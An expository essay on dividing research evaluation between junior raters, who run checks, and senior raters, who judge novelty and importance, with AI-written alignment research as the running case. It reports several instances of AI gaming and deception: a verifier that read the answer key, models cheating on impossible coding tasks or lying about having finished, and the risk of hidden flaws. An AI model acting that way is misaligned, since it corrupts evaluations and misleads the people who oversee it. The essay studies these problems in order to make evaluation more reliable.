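# Splitting Research Evaluation into Parts That Junior Raters Can Judge

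## Why split the evaluation of research between junior and senior raters?

Research evaluation means deciding how good a piece of research is. Journals and conferences do this through peer review, funders do it when they choose among proposals, and AI developers have begun to do it to train models that carry out research. A verdict on a paper usually combines answers to two kinds of question. The checkable components of an evaluation are questions that a rater can answer by following a written procedure with bounded time and effort, and whose answers someone else can audit, such as whether the code runs, whether the p-value is right, and whether the cited paper contains the claim. The judgment components, such as whether the idea is new or the problem was worth a year of work, have no such procedure, and two competent raters can disagree about them without either having made a mistake.

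In a split evaluation, junior raters would do the checks. These raters have basic technical training but little research experience, such as undergraduates, new doctoral students and research assistants. They might work as assisted raters, using an AI system that searches, runs code or points out possible errors. Senior raters, who are researchers with a long record in the field, would keep the judgments, especially those that require research taste, the ability to tell before the results are in which questions and approaches will be worth the effort.

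### AI systems as producers of research

The split matters most in alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. The field has more open questions than people to work on them, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, therefore gave one of those questions to nine instances of Claude. The problem was how a weak model can teach a stronger one to tell which of two chat responses is better. A score of 0 meant that the student did no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 meant that the student reached its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The Claude instances reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. When Anthropic tried the best method on one of its production models, it found no statistically significant gain.

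Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, went further and had agents propose training methods for ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents proposed 1,601 methods at roughly $4 an hour in model fees, while the team paid human researchers $150 an hour. On the seven failures for which people submitted ideas, the best agent method beat the best human one. The comparison favors the agents, since the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and each agent result is the best of about 150 noisy scores.

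Public benchmarks decided which method won in that experiment, so nobody had to rate the research. Such benchmarks exist only for failures that people already know how to measure, and for other research somebody has to read the paper and judge it. Even Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), a summary of the same work, calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

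In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team based at Princeton describes asking researchers who had written two unpublished AI papers to write down the questions those papers addressed. Agents got six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. The same researchers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The abstract of the underlying study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, concludes that agents can do the engineering but lack, among other things, a sense of how good work must be to be published. Two papers is a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them.

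Engineering also remains unsolved, at least outside machine learning. In *PAPERBENCHX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) had agents try to reproduce published results on 93 tasks from 12 research areas. The best of ten configurations earned 59.08% in partial credit but fully reproduced only 13 tasks (13.98%).

The largest trial so far ran from August to November 2026. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint that Maier (2026) summarises in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, reports that agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks, with code and data attached. Two AI judges compared 202 of these with human preprints on a ten-point scale. The agents' papers scored 2.01 points higher on experimental rigour, while the human papers scored 0.39 higher on novelty and 0.30 higher on significance. These scores deserve only modest weight, because the judges read the text without running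 any code and the agents' overall lead came entirely from one laboratory. A separate comparison on continual learning (how a model can learn new tasks without losing old ones) found a much wider gap, with 90% of the human papers introducing a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, against 20% of the agents' studies. But major conferences had already selected all the human papers in that comparison, which explains some of the gap.

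### From a rating to a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it produces. Applied to research, one round goes like this. The model writes several outputs for the same prompt, say two plans for an experiment. A rater scores each plan, or picks the better one. The developer can feed that score straight into training as the reward. Or the developer can collect many ratings and fit a reward model, a second network that predicts the rating a person would give and can therefore score outputs that no person has read. Where the ratings are comparisons, the usual approach gives every output x a number r(x) and assumes that

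P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two numbers are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either output; if A's number is higher by 1, the rater picks A about 73% of the time. Fitting the reward model means adjusting r to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The training algorithm then changes the research model's parameters to make high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward outputs less likely, and the next round begins.

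The quality of the research affects this loop only through the rating, and a good plan can get the same rating as one that merely looked good to a tired reader. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that the errors that remain after training on such ratings tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

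The loop also takes many ratings. Llama 2-Chat, a chat model that Meta released in 2023, used over 1.4 million human comparisons, according to Chen and colleagues. Comparing chat replies takes minutes at most. If each comparison took an hour, the same number would take nearly 800 working years. Training a reward model for research might take far fewer comparisons, but the raters would have to be able to read research.

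### Why senior time runs short

Senior raters are scarce. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* puts the number of full-time researchers seriously concerned with catastrophic AI risk at about 100 in 2018 and about 600 by 2025. Only some of those 600 have a long record, and they have their own research to do.

Reading is also slow. If a careful report on a paper with code and data takes four hours, the 936 agent studies would take 3,744 hours, or eight people working full time for the twelve weeks in which the agents wrote them. At $150 an hour, that would cost about $560,000. Understanding why a study went wrong can take far longer. The Princeton team spent over a hundred hours on the logs behind its two rejected papers. In the twelve-week experiment, people still had to go through the output and decide which results deserved attention, according to the Russian news report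 *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). Bowkis and colleagues add that the volume may push reviewers to hurry and miss more.

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, the alignment researcher David Africa (2026) gives a reason to expect the shortage to get worse. He argues that five properties determine how fast AI takes over a research task: how easily someone can verify the output, how well specified the task is, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists, and how many domains the work combines. He expects AI to take over specified execution first, such as running a set of benchmarks on a new model or implementing a method from a paper. Open-ended technical work within a domain is next, followed by formalisation and then strategic judgment about which directions to pursue. Formalisation means turning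 a vague worry into a precise question, for example defining "deceptive alignment" (roughly, a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals) precisely enough that a test for it tests the right thing. In March 2026, he expected AI to do nearly all specified execution, for most tasks relevant to alignment, within six to twelve months. Over 18 months, he expected AI to roughly double output in formalisation without a step change, and he did not expect it to take over research taste.

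When experiments become cheap, a field can run many more of them, and good judgment about which experiments to run and which results to believe becomes scarce. Each hour of that judgment also affects more work than it used to. Africa therefore advises funders to stop paying for implementation capacity and to invest in researchers with taste.

He acknowledges that his evidence is uneven. He can cite many benchmarks for execution, but he calls the quantitative evidence for formalisation "thin", and his evidence for strategic judgment consists mostly of things that nobody has yet claimed to automate. He also allows that taste may be something a machine can search for. The experiment by Chen and colleagues is some evidence against his view, because 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But people had already picked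 the failures and the benchmarks, which is the strategic part, and all the runs drew on the same literature. The rejected papers from Princeton fit his account better, because the agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them on the basis of poor or synthetic data.

Africa writes about who should direct research, which is a different job from rating finished research. His argument applies to rating only if people use the same taste to pick good projects and to recognise good papers. That is plausible, but he doesn't test it.

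### The proposal as two claims

Stated exactly, the case for splitting the work rests on two claims, and either can fail while the other holds.

1. The checking claim: junior or assisted raters can do the checkable components about as well as senior raters do them.
2. The savings claim: what remains after the checks is small enough, and senior raters are good enough at it, for the saved time to matter.

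The claim that junior raters can check code depends on their error rates. If they pass broken code, or flag so much sound code that a senior has to check it again anyway, the split fails however good the seniors' judgment is.

Splitting the evaluation multiplies the number of papers one senior rater can rate by 1 / (1 − c + o), where c is the share of the senior's time now spent on checkable components and o is the extra time, as a share of the old total, that the senior would spend reading junior reports and settling disputes. With c at 0.3 and o at 0.1, the factor is 1.25, which hardly justifies hiring junior raters. With c at 0.8 and the same overhead, it is 3.3. Much of the scheme's value therefore depends on where the line between checks and judgments falls. That line is not obvious, since many tasks that look like checks involve small judgment calls.

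Splitting the work may also fail to improve the quality of the evaluation. If senior raters disagree about novelty and importance as much as anyone else does, using the hours they save to make more of these judgments will produce more noise. Senior raters may also judge well partly because they do the checks, and someone who has never opened the data may have a worse sense of what the result is worth.

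Bowkis and colleagues discuss the same idea more generally. Scalable oversight methods help people supervise AI work they could not reliably judge unaided, and many of these methods break a hard evaluation into subtasks. The authors think this helps as long as people judge each subtask more accurately than they would judge the whole, but they leave open whether that holds for alignment research.

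### Measuring agreement and correctness

Reliability is how far raters agree with one another, or with themselves on a second reading. Validity is how far a rating measures what it is meant to measure. Suppose two junior raters check whether the code behind ten papers supports the headline result. Both run each script and see whether it prints the reported number. They agree perfectly, passing the same eight papers and failing the same two. But in three of the eight, the script reads the correct answers from a file. Both raters are wrong about all three, and comparing their ratings would not reveal the error. Maier recounts a similar case from a journal that the agents in the twelve-week experiment founded. The agent editor opened the code of three queued submissions and found in one of them a verifier that looked up the answer key.

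The simplest measure of reliability is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same mark. It can look high by luck. Say that two raters each mark 100 papers on whether the code reproduces the main result:

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 70 | 10 |
| Rater A: no | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 papers. But each says yes 80% of the time, and two people who handed out yeses at that rate without looking at the papers would still agree quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

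κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.80, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The two raters would both say yes by chance with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both say no with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so p_e is 0.68. Kappa is then 0.12 / 0.32, or 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate. If each rater had said yes to half the papers, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

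F1 measures something else, namely how well a rater finds errors when a reference list says where they are. Precision is the share of the rater's objections that are correct, and recall is the share of the real errors that the rater finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

At the agents' journal, text-only referees, which are AI agents that read manuscripts without running the code, saw 16 drafts with a known flaw and 16 corrected versions. Maier reports that they caught the flaw in 11 of the broken drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected ones. If those ten count as false alarms, precision is 11/21, or 0.52, recall is 11/16, or 0.69, and F1 is 0.59. A referee that objected to all 32 manuscripts would have had a higher F1, 0.67, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Kappa between the referees' verdicts and the truth is 0.06, barely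 above chance. F1 gives no credit for correctly passing sound work, so it means little unless the reader knows how common errors were in the sample.

In that case the flaws were known. Most research has no answer key, so a study of junior raters has to use a senior rater's verdict as the reference. A high F1 or kappa then shows that the juniors' verdicts come close to the senior's, and any mistakes the senior made count as correct answers.

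## Which parts of a research evaluation can be checked, and which need judgment?

How much time a split saves depends mostly on how much of a senior rater's work consists of checks, so someone has to decide which questions are checks. A question is a check if it passes four tests.

1. The answer does not depend on the rater's preferences. A rater who finds the topic dull and a rater who loves it should give the same answer about whether a script runs. They may well disagree about whether anyone should have written it.
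2. Someone can write the procedure down, completely enough for a stranger to the project to follow it.
3. A rater can get the evidence at a bounded cost. Whether a finding holds on a model a hundred times larger has a definite answer, but few reviewers could pay to find out.
4. Someone else can audit the verdict. "It failed when I tried it" gives a second person little to go on. A log with the command, the software versions and the error message shows whether the rater made a slip.

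A question can pass all four and still trip up junior raters in practice, which only an experiment can reveal.

### An invented paper about detecting lies

Suppose an AI system writes a paper about a lie detector for language models. As a model processes text, it computes numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text or the model from those numbers. The AI system told three models to answer factual questions, sometimes truthfully and sometimes falsely, and trained a probe on each model to tell the two kinds of answer apart. The abstract claims that the probe detects lying with 95% accuracy, on three models, for the first time. The code comes with the paper.

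The table applies the four tests to twelve questions that a reviewer might ask. "Partly" means that only part of the question passes the test.

| Question | Free of preferences | Written procedure | Bounded cost | Auditable | Left to judgment in the probe paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the code run? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | How many repairs a rater may make before failing it |
| Does the code do what the paper says? | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Which mismatches could change the result |
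| Did the authors compute the statistics correctly? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Does the statistical method fit? | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Whether the test answers count as independent |
| Do the results reproduce? | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | How close is close enough |
| Do the cited works exist? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Do they support the claims? | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Whether a paraphrase overstates the finding |
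| Are the baselines fair? | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Which rival methods the probe has to beat |
| Does the metric measure what the authors say it measures? | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Whether false answers on request count as lying |
| Is the work new? | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | How different a probe must be to count as new |
| Does it matter? | No | No | No | No | Nearly everything |
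| Is the direction promising? | Partly | No | No | Years later | A forecast of what the work will lead to |

Of the twelve questions, three pass every test and the last two pass almost none. A junior rater can settle the main part of each of the other seven, but the rest needs judgment.

Suppose a paper states that no test questions were used to train the probe. A junior rater can check this by opening the script that splits the data and looking for questions that appear in both the training and test sets. If the true answer about the capital of France is in the training set and the false one is in the test set, the statement is wrong, and the rater can fix the split and run the script again. But code usually differs from the paper in many small ways, such as a different learning rate or a few discarded examples, and it takes some experience to know which differences could change the main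 result.

This check deserves priority when an AI system wrote the code. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 lied in 29% of samples about having finished. They say people can still catch many such errors fairly easily.

The statistics divide in a similar way. Say that the probe classifies 380 of 400 test answers correctly on one of the models. The usual margin of error is

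1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 400) = 0.021

or about 2 percentage points either way, and anyone can redo that sum. The formula assumes that the 400 answers are independent. If they come from 40 topics with ten answers each, the probe may get most of a topic right or most of it wrong, and then 400 answers carry less information than they seem to. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers on the same topic, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5, and the margin widens to about 5 points. The arithmetic is still easy, but somebody has to notice that the topics matter. Once an experienced researcher has written "do the observations come in groups?" into a checklist, or into a rubric tree of many small criteria, a junior rater can ask it of every paper. The line between checks and judgments can therefore move as people write more of their judgment down.

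A baseline is a simpler or older method that the new one has to beat. The obvious one here is a classifier that uses only the words of the answer, not the activations. If it reaches 93%, the probe adds very little. A junior rater can check whether the paper reports such a baseline and whether the system tuned it as carefully as the probe, but knowing to ask for this baseline takes familiarity with the field.

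A rater can refute a "for the first time" claim by finding one earlier paper with a similar probe, but no number of failed searches can confirm it. The rater can record the search terms and databases so that a second person can judge how thorough the search was.

Part of judging a result's importance is arithmetic that a junior rater can do. Suppose that one in a hundred answers from a deployed model is a lie, and that the probe errs 5% of the time on both lies and honest answers. Among 10,000 answers, it flags 95 of the 100 lies and 495 of the 9,900 honest answers, so only 16% of the answers it flags are lies. Whether such a detector is still worth having depends on what a developer would do with a flagged answer and what else is available, and reasonable people will differ about that.

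The question of whether a research direction is promising has an answer, but not when the rater needs it. In five years people may know whether probes of this kind led anywhere, but until then nobody can audit the rater's verdict.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Bowkis and colleagues divide tasks slightly differently. Following the alignment researcher Jan Leike, they call a task crisp if it has clear evaluation criteria and experts reliably agree on the correct answers. Proving a mathematical result and writing code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

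Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Almost everyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though hardly anyone could write down a full procedure for doing so. A junior rater could do this task even though it fails the procedure test. Research evaluation may contain similar questions, such as whether a paper's introduction matches its results. Junior raters could answer these too, once someone has shown that their answers match those of experts.

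In a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, human judgment about whether the output is correct is systematically flawed, even among senior raters. The paper's example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that 19th-century physicists thought light waves travelled through. They widely accepted it without supporting evidence, so a panel of the best physicists of 1880 would have largely agreed with one another and been wrong. Later experiments exposed the mistake. The authors think alignment research can't count on the same correction, because an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

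One hard-to-supervise task bears directly on the lying probe. The authors call it "measuring what you care about". A developer wants to know whether an advanced model would deceive people when the stakes are high, but cannot safely put the model in that position and watch. Researchers therefore study proxies, including honesty tests, models deliberately trained to misbehave, and probes on activations. Someone then has to judge how much the proxy says about the real thing. (The authors pair this with the problem of adding up pieces of evidence that may share the same mistake.)

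In the invented paper, the models gave false answers because they were prompted to. The probe may have learned to detect that instruction, or signs that a model is producing an unlikely answer, and it might miss cases where a model misleads someone without being instructed to. A rater could check every line, rerun the code, reproduce the 95%, and truthfully report no errors without discovering this problem.

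The authors argue that this problem arises less often when improving a model's capabilities, because the properties that researchers want there are generally easy to measure. Less of alignment research can therefore be checked than a count of its code and statistics would suggest. The authors also warn that tasks that look well defined involve many judgment calls. In automated red teaming, where an AI system searches for ways to make another model misbehave, someone has to choose which behaviours to look for, build the setting, interpret what the model did and decide how to present it.

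Written procedures can also miss mistakes in AI-written research, because people write them with familiar human mistakes in mind. The paper gives the example of an agent that names a test file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a checklist based on human errors would probably not mention file names.

This argument is supported only by examples. Nobody has counted what share of alignment research is crisp, and the aether is a hand-picked case. The authors do propose a way to study part of the question. Researchers would choose tasks that are easy for a specialist to supervise but hard for anyone else, use the specialist's verdict as the answer key, and test which kinds of help bring non-specialists closer to it. Junior and assisted raters would be natural subjects for such an experiment.

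### Empirical and conceptual alignment research

In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number-go-up" domains, people mainly ask whether a precise metric improved. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well conducted, how to interpret it and what it predicts. These questions are fuzzier, but experiments and mathematics constrain the answers. In conceptual research, neither is available in time, so people can only think about the work and argue. His main examples of conceptual research are philosophy, futurism and certain kinds of political debate.

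Whether research counts as conceptual depends on how it can be evaluated, not on the kind of thinking that produced it. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but he doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

Alignment research includes all three kinds. Reducing a model's rate of sycophancy is number-go-up research. Carlsmith groups much of the rest with normal science. He calls this part empirical alignment research, and one of his examples is a study of whether auditors could find hidden objectives in a language model. The conceptual part includes identifying threats that nobody can test yet, defining agency formally, and making an overall case that a system is safe.

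When a paper's main result is a higher number on some measure, a junior rater could do most of the evaluation, provided that someone has already established that the measure is worth improving. An empirical paper is more like the table above, with many parts that can be checked and many that need judgment. A conceptual paper leaves the junior rater very little to do. Someone can confirm that the cited works exist and that the author describes them accurately, and can check any proofs, but the paper's value lies almost entirely in its argument, which needs judgment.

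Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating empirical alignment research because rival interpretations of a result often make different predictions. For example, if the lying probe detects lies, it should fire when a model deceives someone without being instructed to, but not when a model follows an instruction to write false lines for a character in a story. If it detects the instruction instead, it should do roughly the reverse. A senior researcher who thinks of these two tests has replaced a judgment about what the probe detects with two checks that a junior rater can run.

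Bowkis and colleagues would probably accept the tests but doubt how far the results generalize. No experiment of this kind puts a highly capable model in a position where lying would bring it real power. The disagreement is about how much of the gap between proxy and target such tests can close before deployment, and neither work gives a numerical estimate.

The boundary between what can be checked and what needs judgment also shifts over time. Carlsmith notes that questions about deceptive alignment began as theory, and that researchers could test some of them as models improved. But he concedes that people disagree even about which existing alignment research is good, and asks, "top-human-expert alignment research according to who?" This disagreement complicates any scheme that uses a senior rater's verdict as its reference.

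He also doubts that breaking a task up will always make it easy enough. He thinks a large team of average online workers would struggle to evaluate new work in string theory, even if the task were cut into many pieces and AI systems debated the relevant points for them. Junior raters have technical training, so the comparison overstates how much they would struggle, but it suggests that some pieces stay hard however small they get.

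How much a check proves also depends on whether the person or AI system that did the work tried to hide flaws. Carlsmith points out that an employer's review might catch every innocent bug and still miss one that an employee set out to hide. Similarly, when checking the script that divides the probe's data, a quick look for duplicate questions is enough if the AI system was careless, but may not be if it reworded the duplicates to disguise them.

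### Journals and funders that separate soundness from importance

Several institutions already ask whether research is sound separately from whether it is important. PLOS ONE, a journal that launched in 2006, built itself on the distinction. PLOS ONE's *Criteria for Publication* set seven conditions:

1. The study reports original research.
2. Nobody has published the results elsewhere.
3. The experiments, statistics and other analyses meet a high technical standard, and the description is detailed enough.
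4. The data support the conclusions.
5. The article is intelligible and in standard English.
6. The research meets the applicable standards of ethics and integrity.
7. The article follows reporting guidelines and community standards for sharing data.

PLOS ONE's guide for editors adds, "DO NOT consider novelty". The journal once justified this by calling editors' views of what is interesting "subjective judgments" that delay publication. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Can a scientific paper be methodologically sound* (2010) quotes that passage and objects to its tone. According to the article, supporters of PLOS ONE's criteria often used them to denounce mainstream journals and were dismissive of editors who judge what is interesting.

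*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) decides whether to accept a paper by asking two questions. According to TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, the more important one is whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the claims. If it doesn't, the authors can add evidence or claim less. The other is whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings and whether the paper communicates them clearly. Reviewers who are unsure whether readers would be interested should assume they would. The journal deliberately avoids the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel" in this second criterion. It also warns that papers generated entirely by current AI systems are unlikely to meet it.

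Judgments of importance come later and from more senior people. Under TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, an action editor nominates a paper for Featured certification, and at least one editor-in-chief must approve it. Outstanding certification needs the approval of all the editors-in-chief, who may award it a year or more after publication, when they can see what became of the work.

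TMLR doesn't require novelty, but it rejects papers that wrongly claim it. For the lying probe, the question is therefore whether "for the first time" is false, which is narrower than whether the idea is new enough. The paper could avoid rejection by dropping the phrase. It could also replace "detects lying" with the less exciting but accurate "distinguishes true from false answers that the model gave on instruction".

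eLife, a life-sciences journal, uses two scales and reports both. Significance runs from landmark through fundamental, important and valuable to useful. Strength of evidence runs from exceptional through compelling, convincing, solid and incomplete to inadequate. "Valuable" findings have theoretical or practical implications for a subfield, and "solid" evidence broadly supports the claims with only minor weaknesses. If the journal covered AI, a reviewer might call the probe paper important and its evidence incomplete, which tells a reader more than a middling overall grade would. As eLife's *Editorial Process* explains, the journal publishes everything that it reviews, with the assessment attached. But its editors first choose which submissions to review, according to where reviews would have the greatest public value, so a judgment much like importance has already taken place. That may be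 why the significance scale has no word for a paper of no use at all.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) makes a similar division when it reviews proposed research. Marine Biological Laboratory's *Announcing a Simplified Review Framework for NIH Research Project Grant Applications* gives the guiding question as "Can and should the proposed research project be conducted?" The framework regroups five older criteria into three factors. According to CAIRIBU's *NIH Simplified Review Framework* (2025), a guide from a urology research network, reviewers give one score from 1 to 9 for the importance of the research, which covers significance and innovation, and another for its rigor and feasibility. They mark expertise and resources only as sufficient or not, and must explain a negative answer. They then weigh all three factors in an overall impact score. The framework applies to applications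 due from 25 January 2025. FASEB's *Washington Update*, from a federation of biology societies, says that one aim was to reduce the influence of applicants' reputations.

NIH also moved some work from reviewers to its own staff. According to NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, staff now handle plans for sharing resources and questions about foreign organisations and select agents (pathogens and toxins under special regulation). This comes closest to the split between junior and senior raters, since people other than the expert reviewers now do these checks. However, the checks are administrative and very different from deciding whether a probe's training data leaked into its test.

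Soundness also includes more than what can be checked. PLOS ONE requires samples "large enough to produce robust results" and rejects unjustified interpretations, and applying either requirement takes expertise. TMLR sends each paper to at least three qualified reviewers. These institutions show that people can write separate criteria for soundness and importance and apply them routinely, but they are not evidence that junior raters could take over judging soundness.

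PLOS ONE's exclusions fit Carlsmith's division well. The journal does not consider hypothesis papers, opinion pieces or policy papers, and much conceptual alignment research would fall into one of those categories. A reviewer who must ignore novelty and importance has little left to assess in a paper without data.

### The grounds for rejecting two agent-written papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* offers a real case, since it reproduces the reviews of both papers that agents wrote for the Princeton-based team. The judges had each spent months on the question they gave the agent. David Africa (whose views on research taste came up earlier) and Konstantinos Voudouris, both of the UK's AI Security Institute, had studied whether changing a model's parameters can control its personality traits. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto had worked on an alarm for when a model's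 predictions from tables of data become less accurate on new data. The judges used the review form from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

The personality paper got 2 out of 6 overall, a reject. Its marks out of 4 were 2 for quality, 1 for clarity, 2 for significance and 3 for originality. Nguyen gave the alarm paper 1 out of 6, a strong reject, with 1 for quality and 2 for everything else.

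The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, carried out hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and supplied code to reproduce their results. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors. The team read all the code the agents committed and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a conclusion more compelling.

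The reviewers' objections look different once each one is divided into what a junior rater could have established and what took more experience.

| Objection | A junior rater could check | Left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Personality paper: it trains on text typical of a trait, then scores the trait by counting typical words | How far the word list overlaps with the training text | Whether the score still measures the trait |
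| Personality paper: the five main traits look hand-picked | Whether the findings extend to ten traits (the review says they don't) | Which traits would be a principled choice |
| Personality paper: changing parameters works no better than adjusting activations | The comparison, which the paper itself reports | Whether the method is then worth having |
| Alarm paper: it concludes from a few failed signals that none can work | How many signals the agent tried | How many failures would justify the conclusion |
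| Alarm paper: its method repeats earlier work | The match with the two earlier papers that Nguyen names | Knowing which papers to look at |
| Alarm paper: the main text and an appendix describe different procedures | The contradiction | Almost nothing |
| Alarm paper: it uses a home-made copy of a rival method whose code is public | Whether the copy performs like the original | How much the difference matters |

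Both papers also broke the nine-page limit, which alone would have led NeurIPS to reject them without review. A program could have caught that.

Most of the objections contain something that can be checked, and several are easy to check once someone has raised them. But the checks would not have settled the verdict. Nguyen asked for tests on more datasets that had changed in realistic ways, but wrote that the results would not change his score. He wanted a new detection method. Africa, by contrast, said that running the experiments he suggested could raise his score.

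AI reviewers made many of the same criticisms as the human experts. The agents sent their drafts to a reviewing subagent and to outside tools. The subagent never recommended acceptance, and like the experts, it objected to the hand-picked traits and the sweeping negative conclusion. But it listed the damaging faults among many minor ones, and the agents treated all the faults as about equally serious. The subagent was also too lenient, mostly recommending a weak reject where the experts saw a clear one. Since both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the subagent would have recognised a good one.

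The agents responded to this feedback by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until they no longer overstated their results. TMLR explicitly allows authors to fix a gap between claims and evidence in this way, and Nguyen praised his agent's paper for documenting its limitations. But Africa observed that his agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". This matters for any scheme that scores soundness separately, because a rater who looked only at whether the evidence supported the claims would have seen steady improvement.

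A rerun of the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced most of the same failures. But the reviewers were co-authors of the study and had their own answers to the same questions. Africa complained that the personality paper "basically misses the point of our paper", an aside he would have left out of a real review. This is a reason to be careful with the scores, but less of a reason to doubt the contradiction between the main text and the appendix, which anyone with the paper can look up.

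## How is an evaluation broken into small items, and do raters then agree more?

Expert reviewers had to write their objections to the two Princeton papers before anyone could sort them into checks and judgments. With a rubric, someone does that sorting before anyone rates the work. In a rubric tree, the rubric's author keeps splitting broad criteria into narrower ones until a rater can mark each piece quickly. Raters mark only the smallest pieces, which are called leaf items.

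Junior raters would receive these leaf items. The tree helps them only if people agree more about small items than about the whole, and it saves senior people time only if they spend less time writing it than it frees up.

### A tree for reproducing a paper

OpenAI has published a set of such trees for machine-learning research. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, gave AI agents 20 papers from a leading conference and asked them to reproduce the results from scratch, without looking at the original code. Each agent had to hand in its own code and a script that runs all the experiments. The team ran the script on a fresh machine and then graded the outcome against a tree made for that paper. The method has six steps:

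1. At the root, the author of the tree writes the overall outcome, such as a successful reproduction of the paper's core contributions.
2. Below it, the author writes the outcomes that together amount to the root, perhaps one for each contribution. A submission that meets all the children of an item also meets the item itself, so nobody has to grade the parent separately.
3. The author splits each child again, and stops when an expert who knows the paper could decide in less than 15 minutes whether a submission meets the item.
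4. Every item gets a weight that reflects its importance relative to its siblings. Difficulty doesn't count.
5. A grader gives each leaf item a 1 or a 0.
6. Each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, and the same rule applies level by level up to the root.

For a parent with k children, the rule is

S(parent) = (w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + wₖSₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where S is a score and w a weight. Suppose that someone tries to reproduce the invented paper about the lying probe, and that the tree has three branches with two leaf items each.

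| Branch (weight) | Leaf item (weight) | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Data (1) | The code keeps all answers to a question on the same side of the split (1) | 1 |
| Data (1) | The script produces true and false answers from all three models (1) | 1 |
| Probe (2) | The code trains the probe on the activations that the paper names (1) | 1 |
| Probe (2) | The script trains a probe for each of the three models (1) | 0 |
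| Results (3) | Accuracy on the first model is between 93% and 97% (1) | 1 |
| Results (3) | Accuracy on the other two models is between 93% and 97% (2) | 0 |

The data branch scores 1, the probe branch 1/2 and the results branch 1/3. The root score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1/2 + 3 × 1/3) / 6, or 50%, although the submission passes four of the six items.

A leaf item's share of the total score is the product of the weight shares at each level from that item to the top. The last item in the table counts for 3/6 × 2/3, a third of the total. The item about the split counts for 1/6 × 1/2, a twelfth. A rater who wrongly passed the last item would raise the score from 50% to 83%, while a mistake on the split item would move it by only 8 points. The split item's small weight is also a problem, because a leaky split could make every accuracy figure meaningless. Some schemes therefore add gates, which are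 criteria that work must pass whatever its other scores.

The weights are judgments too. If the three branches counted equally, the same marks would give a score of 61%. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other versions of their trees would be just as valid. Setting the weights requires knowing why one contribution matters more than another, but a junior rater can apply them without that knowledge.

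### What the leaf items cover

The 20 trees have 8,316 leaf items, and a single paper has between 69 and 1,963. The items come in three types:

- Code development items concern whether the code appears to implement something correctly, such as the step that produces a model's predictions on a named dataset.
- Execution items concern whether a particular step actually ran, for example whether the script evaluated a method on every dataset and recorded the scores.
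- Result match items concern whether the output agrees with a finding in the paper, for example that removing one component lowers the average score in every setting.

The counts for the 20 papers add up to 3,674 code development items, 4,076 execution items and only 566 result match items. In principle the result match items would be enough, since reproducing a paper means matching its results. The other items give partial credit to a submission that completes most of the work. In the probe example, they distinguish someone who built the dataset and one working probe from someone who handed in an empty folder.

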